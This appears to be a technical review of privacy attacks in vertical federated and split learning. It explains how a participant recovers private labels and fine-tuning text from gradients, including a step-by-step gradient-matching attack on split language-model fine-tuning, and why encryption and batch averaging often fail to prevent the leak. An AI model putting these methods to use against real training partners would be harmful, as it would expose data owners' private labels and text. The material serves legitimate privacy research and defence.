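The attacker can therefore use k-means, a standard distance-based clustering algorithm. It starts with one centre for each class, assigns every gradient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the gradients assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Liu and Lyu place each starting centre at the gradient of one example whose label the attacker knows, then give that label to the whole group.

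#### How well the residuals separate

If the attacker could see the residuals, a cosine of 0.5 would mark an exact boundary between pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels. Take two examples of the same class, and let $s$ and $s'$ be the total probability that the model gives to the wrong classes for each. The true class has the entries $-s$ and $-s'$ in the two residuals, which contribute $ss'$ to their dot product, and the other classes can only add to it. The lengths of the residuals are at most $\sqrt2\,s$ and $\sqrt2\,s'$, so

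$$\cos \;\ge\; \frac{ss'}{\sqrt2\,s\cdot\sqrt2\,s'} = \frac12$$

A similar calculation shows that the cosine is at most 0.5 when the classes differ.

At the start of training, the two kinds of pair are far from this boundary. Later they can move close together. Suppose a three-class model has become 90% sure of the right answer for three examples and gives almost all the remaining 10% to one wrong class. The residuals might then be roughly:

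| Example | True class | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) |
| B | 1 | (−0.1, 0, 0.1) |
| C | 2 | (0, −0.1, 0.1) |

B has a cosine of about 0.5 with both A, which shares its class, and C, which doesn't. Liu and Lyu found that accuracy fluctuated in later epochs on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attribute this to shrinking gradients and recommend attacking near the start of training, whereas ExPLoit is better suited to later in training.

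However, the attacker sees the residuals only after the top model has transformed them, which usually blurs the boundary. Liu and Lyu argue that gradients further back have the same mathematical form, but whether those gradients form clear groups depends on how much the transformation varies between examples. Liu and Lyu could find this out only by experiment.

#### Results without a defence

The experiments used six image datasets. The table shows the percentage of labels recovered from gradients when the attacker knows one label per class.

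| Dataset | Classes | Guessing | Cut at the last layer | Cut after the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 9.9 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 9.9 | 100 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0 | 100 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 22.1 |
| Dogs vs. Cats | 2 | 49.7 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Cancer detection | 2 | 48.9 | 100 | 96.4 |

With the cut at the last layer, the attack recovered every label, even on CIFAR-100, where the joint model classified only half of the test images correctly. Moving the cut to just after the first layer hardly protects the labels when there are two classes, even in a 19-layer network. Depth and a large number of classes together make the attack much weaker, but it still recovered 22.1% of the labels on CIFAR-100, over twenty times the rate expected from guessing.

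Batch size had little effect, except that accuracy could fall to 75% when Liu and Lyu trained on one CIFAR-10 image at a time. In that case, the top model's weights change after every example, so each gradient comes from a slightly different model.

The attacker doesn't need to know the proportion of examples in each class or anything about the top model. The attacker does need labelled examples, unless the classes are very unequal in size. This requirement is modest for two classes and harder to meet for a hundred.

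### Recovering text from a language model's gradients

When a client fine-tunes a language model on a rented server, every token in the vocabulary is a class, and Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens. Clustering would be impractical because the attacker would need a known example of each one. But the server often has the weights that the client's layers had before fine-tuning, which are more useful.

*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use this against split language models. Often the model's developer has published its original weights, or the server's owner has given them to the client. Qin and colleagues call knowing these weights but not the current ones "semi-white-box" access. They argue that fine-tuning changes the weights little enough that the old ones can stand in for the current ones.

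They adapted TAG, a gradient-matching attack on language models in horizontal federated learning. Miao and colleagues explained the split-learning version in detail in August 2026, in the paper that introduced the Gradient Mirage defence. The attack has six steps in the three-part arrangement described earlier.

1. The server loads the pretrained weights of the client's last layers into a stand-in and leaves them fixed.
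2. It takes the output of the middle layers that it sent to the client for one batch, and the gradient $G$ that the client returned.
3. For every token position, it creates a stand-in label, which assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary.
4. It runs the stored output through the stand-in, computes the loss against the stand-in labels, and works backwards to a gradient $G'$.
5. It adjusts the stand-in labels to bring $G'$ closer to $G$, and returns to step 4.
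6. After a set number of rounds, it picks the most probable token at each position.

In their experiments, Miao and colleagues measured the mismatch in step 5 as

$$0.65\,\lVert G'-G\rVert_2 + 0.35\,\lVert G'-G\rVert_1$$

where the first norm is the ordinary Euclidean length and the second is the sum of the absolute values. The recovered labels give the client's text, apart from its first token.

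The search is simpler than in ExPLoit because only the labels are unknown. With the stand-in fixed, $G'$ is linear in the stand-in probabilities, so the mismatch has no false minima as a function of those probabilities. ExPLoit, by contrast, can settle on a wrong model and wrong labels that together fit the gradients fairly well.

#### Why a batch gives little cover

In horizontal federated learning, a gradient-matching attacker has to untangle a gradient that mixes all the examples in the batch, whereas in split learning each example has its own rows in $G$. A language model processes the texts in a batch independently, so changing one text's stand-in labels changes only that text's rows in $G'$.

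The texts in a batch share only one number, the total count of valid tokens. The client divides the loss by this count, which scales every row equally. The server can get the count from the attention mask, which marks the positions that hold real text rather than padding, because it needs the mask to run the middle layers. It can therefore treat a batch of eight texts as eight separate problems.

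The tokens within one text don't separate as cleanly, because the client's last layers mix each token's information with that of earlier tokens. But the rows follow the order of the text, so the server knows where each recovered token belongs, whereas attackers in horizontal learning may recover the right tokens in the wrong order.

#### How much text the server recovers

Both research groups scored their results with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in the original and recovered text, allowing gaps. A perfect match scores 1.

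Qin and colleagues tested three models on five datasets in 2024. When the server used only the gradient and the pretrained weights, scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.85. Their attack, BiSR, adds a decoder that drafts the text from the client's embeddings. The server refines the draft by matching the gradients and, in the full version, the embeddings too. On LLaMA2-chat-7B, the gradient alone scored 0.74 to 0.85, the draft refined by gradients scored 0.83 to 0.97, and the full attack scored 0.93 to nearly 1. Starting from the draft usually helped, but on a dataset of programming instructions it did slightly worse than the gradient alone when refined only by gradients.

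Miao and colleagues used the version of BiSR that refines a draft by gradient matching. Their client held the first six layers and the last five, and they repeated the attack every 50 steps during 600 steps of fine-tuning. The datasets contain programming instructions (CodeAlpaca), questions about everyday physical tasks (PIQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives ROUGE-L scores without any defence, first for the mismatch above, then for a version that compares only gradient directions.

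| Model | Dataset | Length and direction | Direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | CodeAlpaca | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | PIQA | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B | CodeAlpaca | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B | PIQA | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | CodeAlpaca | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | PIQA | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | GSM8K | 0.98 | 0.38 |

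Using both length and direction, the server recovered between 96.6% and 99.6% of the tokens. This is better than Qin and colleagues achieved with the same version of the attack, perhaps because Miao and colleagues trained a much larger decoder. The embeddings may therefore account for part of the recovery, and the scores of 0.61 to 0.85 are the safer estimate of how much gradients alone reveal.

Direction alone was enough to separate two classes, but the results in the last column are weak, probably because the stand-in labels are probabilities. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.1, and the true token is "dog". A stand-in label that lies a fifth of the way from this prediction to the truth gives "cat" 0.48 and "dog" 0.28. It produces a gradient with the right direction but a fifth of the right length. A server that compares only directions can't distinguish this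 label from the correct one, and picks "cat".

#### How far the client's weights can drift

The attack depends on the stand-in resembling the client's current layers. Qin and colleagues tested this by training the client's layers on other data before the attack began. Over 24,000 steps of this training, the score for the gradient alone fell from 0.75 to 0.70, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. Almost all of the drop came in the first 4,800 steps. The score for the draft refined by gradients didn't fall. The attack also worked when the client used Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA2, and the server used the original LLaMA2 weights.

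This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't protect the client. However, the extra training used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and Vicuna also started from LLaMA2. The tests don't cover a client that trains its last layers from random weights. The server would then have no pretrained substitute for those layers and would have to learn one, as in ExPLoit, but for tens of thousands of classes.

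The server also recovers only text that counts towards the loss. In instruction fine-tuning, a client often computes the loss on the answers but not the questions. Miao and colleagues found that the attack then reconstructed the answers well but the questions poorly. They support this with sample texts rather than recovery rates.

### What each attacker needs

| Attack | Knowledge required | Weak spots |
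|---|---|---|
| Trying every label (Qiu and colleagues) | The label party's current model | Useless if the label party keeps its model private |
| ExPLoit (Kariyappa and Qureshi) | The class shares, and one label per class if the classes are equally common | Early epochs, many classes, a large top model unlike the stand-in |
| Clustering (Liu and Lyu) | One label per class, or unequal classes | Many classes combined with an early cut, batches of one example |
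| Matching with pretrained weights (Miao and colleagues) | The architecture and pretrained weights of the client's last layers | Tokens outside the loss, comparing directions only |

Of the two attacks that need no knowledge of the top model, clustering is the more worrying in the example of the platform and the advertiser. There are only two classes, and buyers are rare, so the platform could tell which group contains the buyers without any known labels. The two-class results suggest that the advertiser would gain little protection by moving most of the network to its own side. A hospital predicting one of a hundred diagnoses would be safer with a deep top model, as long as it did not build that model from public weights.

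Clustering works best on gradients from the first epochs, and ExPLoit works best on those from later epochs. A feature party that stored all its gradients could therefore run both attacks after training and trust the labels they agreed on most.

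## Why does encrypting the exchanged values not remove the leak?

Encryption hides a value only from people who lack the key, but every attack described so far starts from gradients that the receiving party can read. In the advertising example, the potential attacker is the platform, which is also the intended reader because it needs the gradient to update its bottom model. If the advertiser encrypts the table of gradients and the platform decrypts it, the platform has the same numbers as before and can sort the users in the same way.

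Encryption does not remove the leak if the receiving party ends up with a readable gradient and can work out labels from that gradient and the data it already has. How the gradient was computed and delivered then makes no difference. Encryption can still help by changing which gradient the party reads, for example an average over a batch instead of one gradient per user.

### What secure computation guarantees

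In secure multiparty computation, a branch of cryptography, several parties compute a function of their private data without pooling it. Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, explain its standard definition of security with an imaginary person whom everyone trusts. Each party gives its input to this person, who computes the function and gives each party its output. A real protocol is secure if no attacker can do more harm in it than in this imaginary setting.

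For an honest-but-curious party, a proof of security usually takes the form of a simulator. This is a program that gets only the party's input and output, and produces a convincing imitation of everything the party sees during the protocol:

$$\text{view} \;\approx\; \mathrm{Sim}(\text{input},\,\text{output})$$

The sign ≈ means no efficient test can distinguish the two. If such a program exists, the party learns nothing from the messages that it could not have worked out from its own input and output.

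The definition does not limit what a party can infer from the output. Lindell and Pinkas give the example of two parties who compute the median of their combined numbers. If both parties have the same number of values and the median is smaller than all of the first party's values, the first party learns that all of the other's values are smaller than its own. They call this "allowed" because the parties asked for the median. Their survey is about how to compute a function securely, which they treat as a separate question from whether the function is safe to compute at all.

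Suppose the trusted person takes the platform's viewing records and the advertiser's purchase list, carries out one training step, and gives the platform a gradient for each user. The platform could read the labels from the directions of those gradients. A protocol that perfectly reproduced what this person does would therefore be secure by the definition and still reveal the purchase list.

### Who reads what

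Developers encrypt vertical training in three main ways. With encrypted transport, each party encrypts the messages it sends and the recipient decrypts them. With homomorphic encryption, the parties compute on encrypted values for individual users, and only the batch-averaged gradient is decrypted. With secret sharing, the parties split every value into random pieces, compute on the pieces, and combine them only to reveal each party's gradient.

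| Arrangement | What the platform reads | What the advertiser reads |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transport | A gradient for every user | An embedding for every user |
| Homomorphic encryption, averages decrypted | The batch-averaged gradient of its weights | The gradient of its own weights, and in some versions the platform's share of each logit |
| Secret sharing, gradients revealed | The batch-averaged gradient of its weights | The batch-averaged gradient of its weights |

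All three stop an outsider who taps the line, and that alone is a good reason to encrypt.

### Encrypted transport and the decoy rows

Most encrypted transport uses TLS, the protocol that also secures web pages. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, report a case where every link used TLS 1.3, the current version, and the gradient still leaked information to the machine that received it.

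Their system uses the three-part arrangement described earlier, with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The client is a trusted computer, and the server is a rented cloud machine. To protect the activations it sends forward, the client compresses each token's activations to 64 numbers, rotates and shuffles them with fresh random keys for each request, and adds noise. It also mixes 48 decoy rows, taken from other training text, with every 32 real ones to hide from the server which rows are real.

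The gradient went back without any such protection. The trusted computer leaves the decoys out of the loss, so changing a decoy's values does not change the loss, and the decoy's gradient is exactly zero. A real row has a label, and its residual is practically never exactly zero. The cloud machine could therefore identify the decoys by their rows of zeros. Politis and Pappas trained the system nine times with different random seeds and examined 4,096 frames of 80 rows each from every run. The zeros separated the real rows from the decoys in every frame.

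This exposed which rows were real, but not the text in them. To measure how much text an attacker could recover, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the tokens. Always guessing the most common token is right about 5–6% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points higher, with an average gain of 0.92, or about one extra token in a hundred. Most of this gain came from the activations, after the attacker had removed the decoys. The researchers did not adapt gradient-matching attacks to the system, so the result is much weaker evidence about text recovery than about the decoys.

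Politis and Pappas call the zeros "an implementation and system-design defect". Other split systems need not have this defect, and most use no decoys. The case still clearly shows what transport encryption does not protect against, because the machine that read the zeros held the TLS key. The system had passed its original privacy test, but that test covered only the activations sent forward.

The main configuration arguably harmed the language model too much for practical use, so the researchers also ran a version in which the cloud machine replaced four layers instead of eleven. This version kept the model's quality within their limit, and the zeros again identified the real rows in every frame, in all six runs on two datasets. Limiting the length of each gradient row and adding random noise removed the pattern and raised the model's loss on held-out text by only about 0.01. The researchers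 did not measure five other classes of attack, including those that combine observations from many training steps.

### Homomorphic encryption, message by message

Additively homomorphic encryption lets a party calculate with numbers it cannot read. If $[u]$ stands for the encryption of $u$, anyone with the public key can compute

$$[u]+[v]=[u+v] \qquad\text{and}\qquad k\,[u]=[ku]$$

for a known number $k$. Multiplying two encrypted numbers is not possible, and only the holder of the private key can decrypt.

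Hardy and colleagues use the Paillier scheme. Its private key is a pair of large primes, and its public key is their product $N$. To encrypt $x$, a party picks a random number $r$ and computes $g^x r^N$ modulo $N^2$, where $g$ is a public constant. Multiplying two ciphertexts then adds the numbers inside them:

$$(g^{x}r^{N})\,(g^{y}s^{N}) = g^{x+y}\,(rs)^{N}$$

The random factor makes two encryptions of the same number look different. Without it, the platform could encrypt each possible value itself and see which one matched.

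The sigmoid function involves an exponential, which this kind of encryption cannot handle, so Hardy and colleagues replace it with a straight line, $\sigma(\ell)\approx \tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell$. They train a logistic regression, in which the logit is the advertiser's part $\ell_A$ plus the platform's part $\ell_P$. With labels written as 0 and 1, the residual becomes

$$p-y \;\approx\; \left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell_A-y\right)+\tfrac14\ell_P$$

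The advertiser can compute the bracket alone, and the platform can compute the rest.

#### With a coordinator

In the protocol of Hardy and colleagues, the third party that matched the records also coordinates the training.

1. The coordinator creates the keys and keeps the private one. It sends the public key to the platform and the advertiser, with an encrypted mark for each row: 1 for a true match and 0 for a row without one.
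2. At each training step, it sends the current weights to the advertiser.
3. The advertiser chooses a batch and computes its part of each residual. It multiplies each result by the encrypted mark, which turns unmatched rows into encrypted zeros. It sends the results to the platform with the weights and the row numbers.
4. The platform adds its own part, also multiplied by the mark, and now has an encrypted residual for each row. It multiplies each residual by that row's features and adds up the products, which gives the encrypted gradient of its weights. It sends the encrypted residuals and gradient to the advertiser.
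5. The advertiser computes the encrypted gradient of its own weights from the same residuals and sends both gradients to the coordinator.
6. The coordinator decrypts the gradients, updates the weights and starts the next step.

Nobody reads a residual. The platform has the residuals only in encrypted form, and the coordinator, who could decrypt them, receives only sums over the batch. But at the next step the platform receives the new weights $\theta'$ unencrypted. It already has the old weights $\theta$ and knows the learning rate $\eta$ and the regularisation strength $\gamma$ (regularisation is a small pull on the weights towards zero). Hardy and colleagues point out that this is enough to calculate the gradient:

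$$\nabla L = \frac{\theta-\theta'}{\eta}-\gamma\theta$$

The platform therefore learns the batch-averaged gradient of the whole model, including the advertiser's weights, even though no message it receives contains a gradient. Hardy and colleagues do not treat the gradient as private.

The way the values are encrypted can also leak labels. All weights start at zero, so at the first step the advertiser's part of a residual is −0.5 for a buyer and 0.5 for anyone else. The advertiser multiplies each encrypted mark by this number and sends the result. The platform has the same encrypted marks, so it could multiply each one by both numbers and see which result matches. Hardy and colleagues prevent this by adding a fresh encryption of zero after each multiplication, which changes the random factor but not the encrypted value.

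The researchers acknowledge another leak they had not yet removed. Their encoding stores each number as an encrypted integer with an unencrypted exponent, so the number's rough size is public. If the advertiser's part of the logit is −1.6, its part of the residual is −0.9 for a buyer and 0.1 for a non-buyer, and with a fine enough scale the exponent would distinguish the two. A coarser scale reduces the leak, and they expect the protocol would also work with a fixed exponent, which would remove it.

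#### With a random mask instead of a coordinator

Two companies may not find a third party that both trust, so *Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) gives the private key to the label party. Suppose a batch has three users and only the first bought. Their residuals are −0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the platform's only feature has the values 3, 1 and 2. Multiplying each residual by that user's feature value and averaging the products gives the platform's gradient, (−2.7 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 = −0.8. The platform obtains this gradient in four messages.

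| Message | Content | Can the recipient read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Platform to advertiser | The platform's part of each logit | Yes |
| Advertiser to platform | Encrypted residuals: −0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | No |
| Platform to advertiser | Encrypted gradient plus a random number: −0.8 + 57.3 | Only the total, 56.5 |
| Advertiser to platform | The decrypted total, 56.5 | Yes, and subtracting 57.3 gives −0.8 |

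The random number, or mask, protects the platform's features. The advertiser knows the residuals, and Yang and colleagues calculate that it could work out those features if it saw the gradient at enough steps. The mask doesn't protect the labels, because the platform chose it and removes it.

The platform's parts of the logits travel unencrypted here, which lets the advertiser use the exact sigmoid. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?*, describe a version that encrypts these too and uses the straight-line approximation. As they write it out, it produces the label party's gradient:

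1. The platform encrypts its part of each logit with its own key and sends the results to the advertiser.
2. The advertiser multiplies each one by that user's features, adds up the products, and subtracts an encrypted random vector.
3. The platform decrypts the total and sends it back.
4. The advertiser adds the random vector again, together with the terms that depend only on its own data and the labels.

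The platform gets its gradient through a similar exchange with the roles reversed, so the advertiser holds the key and encrypts values that contain the labels.

In their 2021 paper on batch label inference, Liu and colleagues describe a mixed design for models with several parties and classes. A trusted third party holds the private key, but each party masks its gradient before sending it for decryption, so the third party doesn't learn the gradient either. They say this design matches real projects such as the open-source framework FATE.

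#### What the averages hide

Decrypting only averages improves on encrypted transport. The platform no longer has a gradient for each user, so it can't check the sign of a residual, rank users by gradient length or compare gradient directions. ExPLoit and the clustering attack also need a separate gradient for each example. Jiang and colleagues make the same distinction in their review of attacks, but note that the attacker may still obtain the batch gradient.

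Hardy and colleagues report that encrypted numbers are at least 2,048 bits long, compared with 64 for ordinary ones. Adding encrypted numbers is also a hundred to a thousand times slower.

An average can also cover very few people. Hardy and colleagues warn that if a batch contains only one true match, the gradient reveals that person's label. The platform's part of the gradient is then a single row of features multiplied by a number, and the sign of that number normally gives the label. The platform can usually also identify the shared customer by checking which row in the batch is proportional to the gradient. If 1% of the rows are matches and a batch has 100 rows, about 37% of batches contain exactly one match. The coordinator knows how many rows match, so it can calculate this risk in advance and stop the training if the batches are too small.

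### Secret sharing

To split the number 7 between two parties, a computer can draw a random number from 0 to 999, say 412, and give it to one party and 595 to the other. The two shares add up to 1,007, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 1,000. Either share alone could belong to any number from 0 to 999, so neither party learns anything from its own share.

Each party can add shared numbers by adding its own shares. Multiplication takes more work. *Secret Sharing based Secure Regressions with Applications* (2020) describes one method in which a trusted outsider prepares "Beaver triples" before training starts. A triple consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product, all three in shared form. To multiply $x$ by $y$, the parties reveal the differences $d=x-a$ and $e=y-b$, which look random because $a$ and $b$ are. They then use the identity

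$$xy = de + d\,b + e\,a + ab$$

Since $d$ and $e$ are now public, each party can calculate its share of the right-hand side from its shares of $a$, $b$ and $ab$. Each party ends up with a share of the product and learns nothing else. A second method needs no outsider but gives a weaker guarantee. Both methods can multiply matrices, and a polynomial replaces the sigmoid.

With these operations, the platform and the advertiser can compute a complete training step without either seeing a logit, a residual or a gradient. The leak returns if the advertiser then sends the platform its share of the platform's gradient, because the platform can add the two shares to get the same batch-averaged gradient that it would get from homomorphic encryption. This argument would not apply during training if the parties kept the gradients and weights split into shares throughout.

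### What the security claims prove

The strongest claims about encryption often cover the calculation but omit its decrypted result. Wang and Wu (2021), in *A Study of Secure Algorithms for Vertical Federated Learning*, describe their training as encrypted from start to finish and conclude that "the privacy concern is released". In their protocol, a bank sends encrypted features to a hospital that has the labels. A helper called Eve holds the private key. At every step, the hospital computes an encrypted gradient and sends it to Eve, who decrypts it and updates the model. Neither the bank nor the hospital reads a gradient during training, so the protocol keeps the labels from the bank at that stage. But Eve reads every gradient, so training isn't wholly encrypted and privacy depends on her.

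Yang and colleagues are more open about the weakness. They show that the platform can solve for the residuals, and so the labels, if it has at least as many features as there are examples. They still conclude that the method is "secure in practice through careful boundary condition checking". Security then depends on the size of the data and the batches as well as on the encryption. It may be hard to keep the number of features below the number of examples, since one of their two test datasets has 105,354 columns, far more than a typical batch has examples.

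Hardy and colleagues describe their protocol as secure against an honest-but-curious adversary, but they add in an appendix that it does not protect against leakage through the model and its successive updates. The two statements are compatible if the gradients count as permitted output. However, someone who reads only the abstract could easily assume that the labels are safe.

*When Homomorphic Encryption Marries Secret Sharing* (2020) proves the security of a step that converts an encrypted table of numbers into two random shares. The party with the encrypted table subtracts random numbers from it and keeps those numbers as its share. The party with the private key decrypts the result to get the other share. The proof uses a simulator, a program that imitates what each party sees. Because each share is random, the simulator can draw random numbers and, for the key holder, encrypt them.

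This is nearly the same as the masking step in the protocol of Yang and colleagues. The advertiser decrypts 56.5 and the platform holds the mask, 57.3. Neither number alone reveals the gradient, −0.8. If the exchange ended there, a proof of this kind would show that neither party had learned the gradient. But the advertiser then sends 56.5 back, which makes the gradient part of the platform's output, so a simulator for the complete exchange would also have to receive the gradient.

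Hu and colleagues' analysis does not depend on the cryptography used. It assumes only that each party obtains the gradient of its own weights at every step. Under certain conditions on the batch size and starting weights, their label attack works whether the parties use homomorphic encryption, secret sharing or a trusted third party. In some experiments, Liu and colleagues recovered more than 90% of the labels using only batch averages, which are commonly presumed safe to share.

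## How are labels computed from the averages that an encrypted protocol releases?

A platform that trains under homomorphic encryption never reads the gradient of a single user. At every step, however, it reads one number for each of its own weights, and it knows the formula behind that number. In logistic regression, the number for feature $j$ is

$$g_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} r_i\,x_{ij}$$

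where $r_i$ is the residual of user $i$ and $x_{ij}$ is that user's value for feature $j$. The platform has $g_j$ because it needs it to update the weight, and the $x_{ij}$ are its own data. Only the residuals are unknown. The average gradient is therefore a set of linear equations, with one equation for each feature and one unknown for each user in the batch.

Take a batch of two users whose features are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and suppose the platform receives the average gradient (0.25, −0.5). Multiplying by the batch size gives

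$$r_1 + 3r_2 = 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2r_1 + r_2 = -1$$

The first equation gives $r_1 = 0.5 - 3r_2$. Substituting that into the second gives $1 - 5r_2 = -1$, so $r_2 = 0.4$ and $r_1 = -0.7$. The first user has a negative residual and therefore the label 1 (bought), while the second has a positive residual and therefore the label 0. The platform also learns that the model predicted purchase probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 for these users. It used only its own data and the average the protocol released, so it did not have to break the encryption.

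Yang and colleagues noted this risk in 2019 for platforms with at least as many features as examples. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Residue-based Label Protection Mechanisms in Vertical Logistic Regression*, turned it into an attack by an honest-but-curious feature party. The attacker needs no labelled examples, accomplice or class imbalance. They argue that the attack would often work in practice, because many companies have thousands of features and choose small batches to make training converge faster. This is plausible for a media platform with thousands of columns of viewing records, but less so for a lender with a dozen features per customer.

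### When the equations have only one solution

Having as many features as users doesn't guarantee a unique solution. If the two users' features are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the second equation is twice the first, so the platform learns only the value of $r_1 + 2r_2$, and many pairs of residuals give that value.

The precise condition, from Tan and colleagues, is that the rank of the platform's table of features must equal the batch size. The rank is the largest number of rows that are independent, meaning that no row is a sum of multiples of the others. Two users with identical viewing records break this condition, because the platform can find only the sum of their residuals. A column adds nothing to the rank if it is zero for everyone in the batch or repeats information from other columns.

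In their 2021 paper on batch label inference, Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks with any number of classes. In their set-up, each party's bottom model computes a share of the $K$ logits, and the protocol adds up the shares and applies the softmax. Let $a_i$ be the list of $M$ numbers that enters the last layer of the platform's bottom model for user $i$, and let $u_i$ be that user's residual, with one entry for each class. The average gradient of the last layer's weights is then a table with $K$ rows and $M$ columns:

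$$Q = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} u_i\,a_i^{\top} = \frac{1}{B}\,UA$$

The columns of $U$ are the residuals, and the rows of $A$ are the lists $a_i$. The platform receives $Q$ and can compute $A$ itself. The theorem is that the platform recovers every label in the batch if $B \le \mathrm{rank}(A)$.

The proof is short. A table's rank can't exceed its number of rows, and $A$ has $B$ rows, so the condition means that all of them are independent. Suppose that two different tables, $U$ and $U'$, both produced $Q$. Then

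$$(U-U')\,A = 0$$

Each row of $U-U'$ is a list of multipliers that makes the rows of $A$ add up to zero. Independent rows add up to zero only if every multiplier is zero, so $U$ and $U'$ are the same. The platform can calculate the one solution directly:

$$U = B\,Q A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}$$

Each column of $U$ has exactly one negative entry, and its position is the user's class.

The argument holds for any number of layers before the last one, because the platform runs those layers itself. For MNIST and NUS-WIDE (a collection of captioned photographs), Liu and colleagues used bottom models with a middle layer of 32 units, so the theorem covers batches of up to 32 examples if the 32 outputs aren't redundant.

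#### With a trainable top model

The last step of the proof depends on the parties' outputs going straight into the softmax. Liu, Lou and colleagues stress this limitation of the sign rule in their 2024 survey, *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning*.

Most of the proof still works when the top model is trainable. The unknown for each user is then the cut-layer gradient $g_i$ instead of the residual, and the average is still a sum of unknowns multiplied by numbers that the platform knows. If the batch is small enough, the platform can recover each user's gradient, which the encryption had hidden. It can then compare the gradients' directions or cluster them as if the advertiser had sent them unencrypted. This is usually enough to find the labels when there are two classes and the top model is shallow. With many classes and a deep top model, the platform faces the same difficulties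 as an attacker who reads unencrypted gradients.

### Batches with more users than equations

Many systems train on batches of hundreds or thousands of users, which may be far more than the rank. The equations then have infinitely many solutions. But the platform needs only the signs of the residuals, not their exact values, and it knows that each residual lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a third user with features (1, 1) joins the two in the example, and the true residuals are −0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The platform now has two equations and three unknowns:

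$$r_1 + 3r_2 + r_3 = 0.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2r_1 + r_2 + r_3 = -0.8$$

Every solution has the form

$$(r_1, r_2, r_3) = (-0.7+2t,\;\; 0.4+t,\;\; 0.2-5t)$$

for some number $t$. All three residuals stay between −1 and 1 only if $t$ is between −0.15 and 0.24. In that range, the first residual is always negative and the second is always positive, so the platform still knows those two labels for certain. The third could have either sign.

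With more than two classes, the constraints are tighter. Liu and colleagues point out that each user's residual must have one negative entry and its entries must add up to zero. They also note that many solutions may put the negative entries in the same places, in which case the attacker doesn't need to know which one is correct.

The first training step can reveal even more. If all weights start at zero, as in Hardy and colleagues' protocol, the model gives every user a probability of 0.5, and every residual is either −0.5 or 0.5. Suppose three users have the values 1, 2 and 4 for the platform's only feature. The sum of residuals times features is half of ±1 ± 2 ± 4, and the eight combinations of signs give eight different totals, so the total reveals all three labels. A total of 0.5, for example, is possible only if the first two users bought and the third didn't. Trying every combination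 soon becomes impractical, since a batch of 30 users has about a billion.

#### Least squares

A simpler approach is to choose one of the many solutions and hope that most of its signs are right. *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* estimates the residuals by least squares, which still gives an answer when the rank is too low. If many solutions fit perfectly, standard software returns the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the example with three users, that solution is about (−0.57, 0.47, −0.13), whose signs give the right labels for the first two users and the wrong one for the third.

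The paper tested this attack in 2022 on logistic regression without added noise, along with the gradient inversion attack described below. The table converts the paper's results to leak AUC and compares them with the direction attack, which needs a separate gradient for each user.

| Dataset | Platform's features | Separate gradients, direction | Average, least squares | Average, gradient inversion |
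|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 13 | 1.000 | 0.660 | 0.681 |
| Vehicle | 50 | 1.000 | 0.764 | 0.861 |

Averaging clearly helped here. On Credit, where the label is whether a customer defaulted, a value of 0.66 would be too unreliable to conclude that a particular customer defaulted, but it is still well above chance.

The paper concludes that developers of logistic regression models should prefer cryptographic protection if efficiency isn't crucial. This advice holds only for protocols that also hide the average gradients and the weights, because both attacks on averages in the table need only the information that a protocol like that of Yang and colleagues gives the platform at every step.

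#### Gradient inversion

Liu and colleagues designed gradient inversion for batches that are too large for their theorem. It is a form of gradient matching in which the attacker fits the labels of the whole batch at once. The platform knows its own share of each user's logits, $H_i^{p}$. It doesn't know the advertiser's share or the label, so it creates a stand-in for each, $H_i^{a\prime}$ and $y_i'$, and starts both at random numbers. It then repeats three steps:

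1. It adds its own share of the logits to the stand-in share, applies the softmax and subtracts the stand-in label. This gives a simulated residual for every user.
2. It works backwards from these residuals through its own bottom model and adds up the results, which gives a simulated gradient $\nabla\ell'$ for the batch.
3. It adjusts all the stand-ins by gradient descent to reduce $\lVert \nabla\ell' - \nabla\ell \rVert^2$, the squared distance from the gradient it really received.

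The platform needs no labelled examples and follows the protocol throughout.

The 2021 experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with each party holding one half of every photograph. The table shows the percentage of labels recovered from the batch-averaged gradient.

| Examples in the batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| 512 | 93.4 | 96.9 |
| 2,048 | 89.3 | 92.2 |

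Guessing would recover about 10% of the labels on one dataset and about 1% on the other. Making the batch sixteen times larger lowered the recovery accuracy by only about eight percentage points on each dataset, so typical batch sizes would give little protection in this setting.

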